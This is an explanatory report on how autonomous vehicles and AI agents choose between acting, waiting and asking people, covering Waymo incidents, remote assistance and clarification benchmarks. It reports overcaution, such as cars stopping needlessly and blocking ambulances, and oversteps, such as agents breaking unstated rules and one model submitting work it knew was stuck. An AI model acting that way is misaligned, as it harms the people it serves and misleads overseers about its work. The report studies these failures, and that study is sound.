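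*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea in 488 runs in a university cafeteria. In crowds of nearly 0.8 people per square metre, an extended version of the method did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its overcautious assumption made the robot more dangerous as well as slower, since a robot that stops or swerves in a moving crowd can get in people's way.

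Later planners have tried other ways to prevent freezing. Frozone, a method that Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues published in 2020, predicts where the robot is likely to freeze and steers it around that area. The contingency planner of Peters and colleagues and the probing planner of Sadigh and colleagues avoid the first step towards freezing because both expect people to react to the car.

None of these methods can determine when a car shouldn't expect cooperation. A pedestrian in a cafeteria will usually make room for a robot, and a driver on a busy road may let a car merge, but an officer using a patrol car to hold back freeway traffic won't let a robotaxi through, no matter how it approaches. A planner built to keep a car from freezing has to treat an officer's "stop" as a fixed limit.

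### Injury rates and the missing count of wrong stops

Despite these incidents, Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers reports. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. The researchers worked for or with Waymo, but outsiders can check such figures against police and insurance records.

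The difference is large, and it is good evidence that the cars' overall driving style, including their caution, doesn't lead to more injuries in crashes. A city deciding whether to allow the cars should give this evidence more weight than a few widely shared videos.

The overall crash figure gives the city very little evidence about how driverless cars handle unclear human signals, though, because such signals are rare in ordinary driving. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and driverless cars have 5. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 passes through a junction under an officer's control, and that driverless cars are ten times as likely as human drivers to crash seriously there. If human crashes are spread evenly over the distance, those junctions add only about 0.1 to the driverless cars' total, which is too little to reveal even a serious weakness.

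Crash statistics also leave out most of the harm from stopping. If a stationary car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death is not counted because there was no collision. A car that blocks a junction for 50 minutes may even improve its company's injury record, because the traffic is too slow to injure anyone.

Incident reports can't fill the gap. Waymo had to report the Austin crash to NHTSA because a vehicle involved in it was towed. A car that stops needlessly in front of an officer and sets off again a minute later doesn't trigger a report. If another driver rear-ends it, a crash report will follow, but the report doesn't establish who was at fault or whether the car had a good reason to stop.

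Videos and complaints have the opposite bias. The traffic-break video drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Potter, but few people would watch a video of a robotaxi waiting its turn. People are also more likely to complain when a stopped car blocks a fire station than when it blocks an empty side street, so complaints overstate the harm of a typical wrong stop.

Even a complete list of mistakes wouldn't give an error rate without a count of the occasions when a car could have made one. Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents would be a failure rate of 1.1% if its cars had met 1,000 closures in that period, but only 0.011% if they had met 100,000. Wrong stops should be compared with all the times a car stopped because it was in doubt, including the many stops that held up nobody and the few that may have saved a life. Companies could count those stops from their cars' recordings, but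 they would still have to find out what the officer had meant each time. When a car stayed behind the line, there is often no evidence of whether it was right to stop.

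## Whether answers arrive in time, and what they cost people

Asking looked easy in the roadside example because the officer was standing in front of the car and could answer in four seconds. But many agents ask people who are elsewhere and have other agents to deal with. Driverless-car companies, for example, rely on remote assistants, who answer a car's questions but don't steer it. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco overloaded this system.

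### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation spiked and the resulting backlog added to the congestion. At some junctions, police had to direct traffic.

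The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, asked what had happened. Waymo (2026) replied that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars rose well above normal, and some cars stood at dark junctions until somebody answered. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all of these stops involved dark lights, and Waymo didn't say how long the cars had waited for answers.

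*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It also reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. An ambulance blocked by a stalled Waymo car arrived 40 minutes late. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge in requests had slowed both the hotline and the answers to its cars.

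A modest rise in demand can produce delays like these. Suppose ten people answer questions and each answer takes 20 seconds, so together they can answer 30 a minute. If cars send 24 questions a minute, few wait long, but if they send 36, the queue grows by six a minute. After half an hour 180 cars are waiting, and a new question takes six minutes to reach the front.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, when its fleet was smaller and they may well have made sense. Suppose a car is 99% sure that it may cross, a wrong crossing does 1,000 units of harm, and each second of needless delay does 1. Crossing at once has an expected harm of 10, so asking is worthwhile if the answer comes within about ten seconds but a mistake if it takes six minutes. The car therefore needs an estimate of the current answer time to decide whether to ask.

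Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, who saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the staffing and the late suspension of service. But the software also included a rule that made the cars wait for an answer, however long it took.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dead signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer questions. This is a better remedy than extra staff alone, because hundreds of cars were sending questions about the same event, and one piece of information could answer most of them. But it only works if the cars receive that information, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

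### How quickly remote staff answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance. Waymo, the robotaxi company Zoox and the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) were among those that replied. Waymo said its cars get an answer to a request in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time a person takes to look at the scene and respond.

An average can hide the waits that matter most. If 99% of answers take five seconds and 1% take ten minutes, the average is still only 11 seconds. Waymo gave no figure for its slowest answers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complains in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how close any of the companies is to running short of staff.

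Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 people on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough on an ordinary day because, according to Waymo's letter, cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. It is much less likely to be enough when a single event makes hundreds of cars unsure at once.

Markey's staff paid more attention to network delay. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures, and Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Delays this long can make remote steering dangerous, but they matter less when a person is answering a question, because thinking usually takes longer. With the ambulance behind the car, asking was worthwhile only if the answer came within about 2.1 seconds, and a round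 trip to the Philippines would take half a second of that.

Other companies described ways to cope with slow answers. If nobody replies to an Aurora truck, its timeout action is a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, offers fewer robotaxis, which limits the number of questions before a queue can form.

Remote staff also know less than the officer does. They can see the gesture through the car's cameras, but they have to interpret it just as the car does. According to SFMTA, when a driverless car obstructs a firefighter's work in San Francisco, the firefighter may first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, the firefighter tries to reach the company's remote staff through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car either, it may let the fire crew take control.

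A prompt answer may also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice, but this car didn't. It would have been better for the car to stay stopped and not send the question.

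### Several agents sharing one person

Software agents can overload a person in the same way. Someone who runs five coding agents may come back from lunch to five questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent has one task that lacks a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period the agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question, then keep searching or working while it waits. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

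Searching becomes less promising with every failure, because the information may not be in the records at all. If *p* is the probability that it is there and α is the chance that one search finds it if so, the probability of success after *k* failures is

q(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*)

With *p* at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the fifth only 4%.

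The model has separate penalties for delay, each search, notifying the person, and the time the person spends answering. When the agent should ask depends heavily on the penalty for notifying. In one example with these search probabilities, each period of delay has a penalty of 1 and the agent has no other work to do. The agent should ask at once if the notification penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

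One might expect an agent with other work to put off asking, since it has something useful to do in the meantime. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. Suppose delay, notification and answering each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The information is in the records with a probability of 50%, and one search will find it if it is there. The expected costs work out as follows:

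| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if nobody is available |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The extra work adds 0.5 to the cost of searching first, because a successful search still leaves the work undone. It adds only 0.25 to the cost of asking first, because the agent can do the work while the person answers. Asking first now saves only 0.05 overall. It finishes the task 0.75 periods sooner on average, but raises the chance that the person has to answer a question from 50% to 75%.

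Asking first is worthwhile here only because the agent can withdraw its question if a later search succeeds. If the software didn't allow that, the agent should search first. Waymo's cars have a similar option when they resolve a question before anyone replies. A withdrawn question still takes some of the person's attention if they have already noticed it.

### Which question to answer first

When several questions are waiting, the obvious method is to give each a priority score based on its own task, such as its urgency, and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal. In their example the person is always available and there are up to three tasks:

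- Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer.
- Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person knows its answer.

| Questions waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

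With only A and B in the queue, the person should answer A first, because it is urgent and B can wait a period with little harm. Once C joins the queue, answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting. It is then better to answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. Adding C reverses the order of A and B without changing either of them, so a score calculated for each task separately must be wrong in one of the two cases.

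Some of the robotaxis that stalled during the power cut were blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology-law centre. Staff may have to free a particular car before the others can move, and a system that handles each car separately may not identify which one.

An exact solution that takes every task into account quickly becomes too large to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. The difference gives a price for sharing the person's attention:

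Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the lowest expected cost of task i if it has a person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ is the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j together if they share one. Suppose two agents cannot continue without an answer, their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits an extra two periods on average, so the price is 2. The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the costs of the single tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period it chooses the actions with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost.

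On 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum and 18–31% below the costs of three standard rules for when to ask. The policy also had the lowest average cost in every setting of a test in which language-model agents did purchasing tasks. If only the person can supply the missing answers, the policy's expected cost is at most twice the optimum.

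These results assume that every answer is correct, but the one in Austin was wrong. They also assume that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed, and that each agent's missing information is unrelated to the others'. During the power cut the questions were closely related, so a policy that could give one answer to many agents would have had a large advantage. In this model, each answer settles only one question.

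### When an answer comes too late to help

In Wang and colleagues' model, delay is the only disadvantage of a late answer. But real agents often keep working under a wrong assumption and then have to redo the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value.

The researchers took 84 tasks with information missing from the instructions and stopped the agents from asking for it. They supplied it in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the task normally took. For comparison, agents also did each task with full instructions and, in separate runs, without ever getting the missing information. The experiment covered four models and more than 6,000 runs.

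The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require agents to use outside software tools. The figures show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the agent got the information | Unclear goal | Unclear input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
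| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Clarifying the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as having clear instructions from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so 10% was the first action or two. An agent that is unsure of the goal should therefore ask before it does anything else.

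Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying an input keeps its value until about halfway through a task. Their table supports this only weakly, because there were few tasks, and agents that got the information after 30% or 50% of the work had a success rate just three points above that of agents that never got it. In a set of code-repair tasks, information about rules and limits stayed useful for longer. It raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.81 when it came early, and to 0.68 when it came after 90% of the work.

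The explanation they offer is that an answer can't improve work that the agent has already done on the wrong assumption. If *C*(*t*) is the share of actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing information, the value of an answer is at most

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

Almost everything an agent does depends on its goal, so *C* rises quickly when the goal is unclear. It rises more slowly when an input is unclear, because fewer steps depend on any one input and the agent may find the right data by itself. The advice to keep working while a question is pending is also less useful when the goal is unclear. An agent can compare prices without knowing which delivery time is acceptable, but it can do little until it knows what it is supposed to produce.

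Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first one came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far too late when the goal is unclear. Newer models have replaced all three.

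### How often coding agents ask and people interrupt

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures from real use of Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns, and people interrupted it (for example, by typing "wait, not that one") in 7.1%, according to Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026). According to The Decoder, the agent asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches.

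*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but that experienced users also interrupt more often. With experience, people seem to stop approving actions in advance and correct the agent afterwards instead. That is risky when a mistake can't be undone, because a user who is watching for trouble may notice it only after, for example, the agent has deleted files.

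Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns and that each instruction sets off about ten actions. An agent that saves its question for the end of its first turn may therefore be a quarter of the way through the job when it asks. By Gulati and colleagues' figures, clarifying the goal would have lost much of its value by then. The same study found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which suggests that the questions users most want to answer themselves are about the goal.

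### Interruptions and approvals given without reading

Every question takes a person's attention, sometimes for longer than it takes to answer. Gulati and colleagues cite research from the 2000s which found that the harm from an interruption depends on when it comes, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. Wang and colleagues mention an internal Anthropic study in which employees had started building tools just to sort the competing requests from their agents.

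People sometimes approve requests by reflex, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The best evidence is a coding study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

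Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on other people's code and might have been more careful with their own. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue, and it fits the behaviour of ordinary users, who approve 97% of permission requests.

The agent learns very little from an approval of this kind. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and a reviewer approves all the safe ones. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, an approved command still has a 0.87% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% before the review. If the reviewer caught 89%, the chance would fall to about 0.11%.

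Inattention also makes fewer questions worth asking. Suppose a question takes two minutes of a user's time, including the time to get back to what they were doing, and a wrong action wastes an hour. If the user always catches a mistake when asked, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 3%. If the user catches mistakes only as often as the testers did, the agent should ask only when that chance is above about 25%.

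Users do read some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they describe what the agent will do, which people care about and can judge. They also come early, when an answer about the goal is most useful. One question about the plan may therefore protect a user better than fifty about individual commands.

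The automated check can replace many of the approvals, which only require detecting dangerous commands, but it can't replace clarifying questions. If "the old budget" could mean either of two files, the check may rate both deletions equally safe, and only the user knows which file they meant.

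## Measuring whether agents choose the right response

An agent will ask which file a user means by "the old budget" only if it notices that two files fit the description. If it sees only one meaning, it also has no reason to hold back, probe or keep watching. Any test of how agents choose among the five responses therefore has to start by checking whether they can tell when they are unsure.

### Calibration

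To check an agent's calibration, researchers can collect the signals for which it reported a probability of about 70% that its reading was right, and count how often it was. They then do the same for 80%, 90% and so on.

An agent's probabilities need to be well calibrated, and they also need to differ between clear signals and unclear ones. Suppose officers at a junction mean "come" 70% of the time. Software that reports 70% for every gesture is perfectly calibrated, but the car will always hold, with an expected loss of 7. Software that reports 95% for two-thirds of the gestures and 20% for the rest can be just as well calibrated, and it cuts the expected loss to 4, as in the earlier example of checking which way the officer is facing.

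Many commercial language models don't expose their internal probabilities, so developers often ask a model the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) shows how this can fail. A robot has to execute, question or refuse an instruction. The penalty is 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If every instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should act only when the probability that the instruction is clear is above 5/6, or about 83%. Suppose the model is asked ten times about each instruction and answers "clear" all ten times for nearly every one, but only 80% of those instructions are clear. Calibration then gives each of them an 80% probability of being clear, which is below the threshold, so the robot asks about all of them. With two of the six model configurations that Derner tested, a robot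 relying on votes alone never carried out a clear instruction.

To address this, Derner combined the votes with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. The mean loss per household instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods, and the robot carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. The advantage was less consistent in two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot, where the method was significantly better in only 9 of 18 comparisons. It also needs eleven model responses per decision, and the loss figures don't include the time these take.

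### Doubt about the person and doubt about the task

An agent can be sure what a person wants but unsure whether it can comply. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) gives the example of "Pick up the toy car", which is clear even if the robot can't see the car. "Put a bolt in tray 1", however, is ambiguous if the robot has three types of bolt to choose from.

A single confidence figure doesn't show whether an agent is unsure what the signal means or unsure that it can safely comply. Suppose one car is certain that the officer means "come" but only 70% sure that it can fit past a parked lorry. Another is certain that it can fit but only 70% sure of the gesture. Both might report 70% confidence, but the first should take a closer look at the gap and the second should ask the officer to clarify.

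Doubt about intentions is also harder to calibrate. If the car scrapes the lorry, its developers learn that it misjudged the gap. But a command that deletes the wrong file still runs without error, so the agent's records will show a success unless the user complains. To measure calibration about intent, researchers have to find out what people meant.

### LHAW: long tasks with information removed

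One way to know what the person meant is to start from complete instructions and remove something. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did this with tasks such as repairing code and handling files at a simulated software company. They removed one or two pieces of information, ran agents on the result several times, and kept 285 variants of three kinds:

- In 121, the agents always failed without the missing information.
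- In 94, they sometimes succeeded.
- In 70, they reliably worked out the missing information for themselves.

The last group exposes needless questions, because an agent that asks about these tasks is interrupting someone for nothing.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on 100 variants that required agents to use outside software tools. Three of the models start at 100% because Pu and colleagues had picked tasks that those three could already do.

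| Model | Full instructions | Information missing | Missing, but the agent could ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Letting agents ask questions recovered between 43% and 67% of the lost success. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt but gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked less often. Across all the tasks, an AI judge found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash asked too rarely, and it never asked on the code repairs.

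Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. It asked 124 questions in 300 attempts when told the user was a busy executive, 186 when given no description, and 266 when told the user was sitting beside it waiting to answer. Partial progress on the tasks rose by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 percentage points respectively. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. Whether those last 80 were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time, which Pu and colleagues left for later work.

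### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

Often an agent can't discover an ambiguity until it has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks built around this problem, half coding and half database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, such as the missing definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". The agent can question a simulated colleague, which returns a stored answer if the question concerns a gap and "irrelevant question" otherwise. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

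Trinh and colleagues score questions on precision (P), the share that concern a real gap, and recall (R), the share of gaps that the agent asks about. They combine the two as

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four out of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
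| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| Success with full information | 86% | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Success when the agent had to ask | 5% | 17% | 35% | 39% |
| Gaps it asked about | 14% | 23% | 59% | 61% |
| Questions that missed every gap | 45% | 46% | 64% | 46% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | |
| Success with full information | 67% | 67% | 85% | 69% |
| Success when the agent had to ask | 2% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
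| Gaps it asked about | 24% | 27% | 36% | 35% |
| Questions that missed every gap | 44% | 48% | 53% | 74% |

The success rates understate the agents' judgment, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it asks about all four in 14% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 36% chance of doing so at least once, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

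Claude Opus 4.6 didn't always ask a question when it noticed a gap. In 45% of one category of its failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial coding agents, which come with their own tools for asking questions, on the same tasks in May 2026. With standard settings, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 3% of tasks, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 7%. Some of this software discourages questions once the agent has finished planning, although many of the gaps appear at that stage.

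The researchers then added a second question tool and detailed instructions on when to ask. When they told Codex that it must ask and would fail otherwise, it rose to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code reached only 12% with the same wording and 15% with other instructions. This kind of test therefore measures a model together with its software and instructions.

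### Late 2026: better at asking when help is on offer

The newest models have closed much of the gap on HiL-Bench. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* gave these scores, which appear to be success rates over three attempts for both kinds of task combined:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
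| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The top score is about what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in the spring when it had all the information from the start. When it had to ask, Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the original paper but 38.3 on the leaderboard. Scale Labs seems to have changed something in between, so comparisons within the leaderboard are safer. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, which may have helped newer models. The ranking doesn't include how many questions each model asked, so some models may have improved partly by interrupting more.

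HiL-Bench tells agents in their instructions that a knowledgeable colleague is available. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts how often agents ask questions but gives no replies. It has seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint. The 20,160 runs used four software frameworks and five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. In three of the frameworks, agents asked questions in only 8.5–10.7% of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6%.

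The agents did worst when the instructions left out a rule, such as a ban on opening a certain file. They finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke the missing rule in every one they finished. They couldn't have known the rule, but they could have asked before using tools that opened protected data. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents asked would have raised the success rate from 0% to only 3.2%, compared with a rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing.

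Agents also ask about things they could find out for themselves. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between details a phone assistant can infer from the user's history and details only the user knows. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary, and the best agent asked about 44.3% of the details only the user knew.

### Tests in which the world doesn't wait

In all these tests, the situation doesn't get worse while the agent thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model generates text. One group of tasks tests whether agents ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, contradictory or impossible. Another group tests timing. In one example, the agent has to message the user's colleagues about who should order a cab, and order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes.

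The results for GPT-5 show a direct conflict between the two skills:

| GPT-5 reasoning effort | Ambiguity tasks | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Low | 39.6% | 2.3% |
| High | 51.9% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 at high effort completed 34.4% of the timed tasks when the clock was stopped while it was thinking, so it could often work out what to do, but too slowly to act in time. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models have replaced it.

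Games provide a simpler version of the same problem. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep moving while the model reasons. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on versions of Frogger and Snake that paused until it made each move. When the games ran without pausing, the model lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest speed.

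Current models still have this problem when they control robots. *RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on 60 timed tasks. Its simulator pauses while the model computes, then runs the world forward by the same amount of time before the robot's next action takes effect. The best agent succeeded in 19.0% of attempts when thinking time wasn't counted, but none exceeded 8.2% when it was. People operating the robot remotely succeeded in 96% of attempts, so the deadlines were achievable.

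One of the tasks is to stop when a light turns red. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a robot that never stops, one that stops too late, one that is on time only if its thinking time is ignored, and one that is on time even when thinking time is counted. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that have to press a key within 0.25 to 2 seconds, and records wrong keys separately from late ones. A traffic test would also need to separate wrong responses from late ones, because misreading an officer and thinking for too long require different fixes.

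### No test yet covers the whole decision

The light in *RoboClock* has only one meaning. *Gaia2* includes both unclear requests and deadlines, but scores them in separate groups of tasks. No benchmark published by early December 2026 appears to combine unclear intent with a running clock and also score the choice between acting, holding and asking.

The speech tests come closest, since they time an assistant's response when a user says "right", which may or may not be an interruption. But they don't vary how much harm a delay does, and they don't score whether a clarifying question would have been better. *OVIBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model answering questions about a video can tell if an interruption is a correction, a cancellation or a false alarm. It simulates timing at a fixed speed and doesn't penalize slow responses. Gulati and colleagues varied when a clarification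 arrived, but they measured time in actions, and their agents couldn't ask for the clarification sooner. In *Towards an Extensible Benchmark for Spoken Dialogue with Social Robots*, Kennington, Mead and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark that would cover clarification requests, interruptions and time limits together.

### Scoring a pair of scenes

A test of the whole decision could use pairs of scenes that are identical except for one thing. The officer's gesture stays the same, so an agent can't do well in both scenes just by recognising it. The roadside example provides three such pairs:

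- **Stakes:** an ambulance is waiting behind the car, or the road is empty. The best response changes from asking to proceeding.
- **Answer time:** the officer replies in 4 seconds or in 15. On the ordinary road, the best choice between asking and holding changes from asking (2.8) to holding (7).
- **Deadline:** the gap in the traffic closes after eight seconds or after three. With eight, a four-second question costs nothing. With three, the answer comes too late, and checking which way the officer is facing is better.

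The next table shows the scores for the first pair. The probability of "come" is 70% in both scenes, and the officer answers a question correctly in four seconds. Excess loss is how much worse a response is than the best one available at that moment.

| Response | Ordinary road: expected loss | Excess | Ambulance behind: expected loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed at once | 30 | 27.2 | 30 | 0 |
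| Hold for ten seconds | 7 | 4.2 | 140 | 110 |
| Ask | 2.8 | 0 | 56 | 26 |
| Creep forward | 6.6 | 3.8 | 46.5 | 16.5 |
| Watch for two more seconds | 5.1 | 2.3 | 45 | 15 |

An agent that always asks has an average excess loss of 13.0, and one that always proceeds has 13.6. Each is right in one scene of the pair and badly wrong in the other. An agent that always watches for two more seconds averages 8.7, although it never makes the best choice. A test should therefore also report how often an agent chooses correctly in both scenes of a pair.

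The score uses expected losses because outcomes are partly luck. A car that proceeds on the ordinary road will turn out to be right 70% of the time, and a test based only on results would reward it for taking the risk. The test's designers could estimate the 70% figure by filming many real officers, asking each one afterwards what they had meant, and counting the answers for similar gestures.

Having the agent state its probability before it acts also helps show why it chose the wrong response. On the ordinary road, where the threshold for skipping the question is 96%, a car that drives off after wrongly reporting 98% has misread the officer's signal, while one that drives off after reporting 70% has misjudged the harm.

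Developers also need to know which mistakes an agent makes, so four counts should stand beside the overall score:

- **Wrong moves:** the agent acted against what the person meant.
- **Wrong stops:** it held back when the person wanted it to go on.
- **Late moves:** it did the right thing after the chance had passed.
- **Needless questions:** it asked when another response had a lower expected loss.

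The last definition is stricter than precision in HiL-Bench. HiL-Bench would count a question about the officer's gesture as a good question because it concerns a real gap, but asking it while the ambulance waits is the wrong choice.

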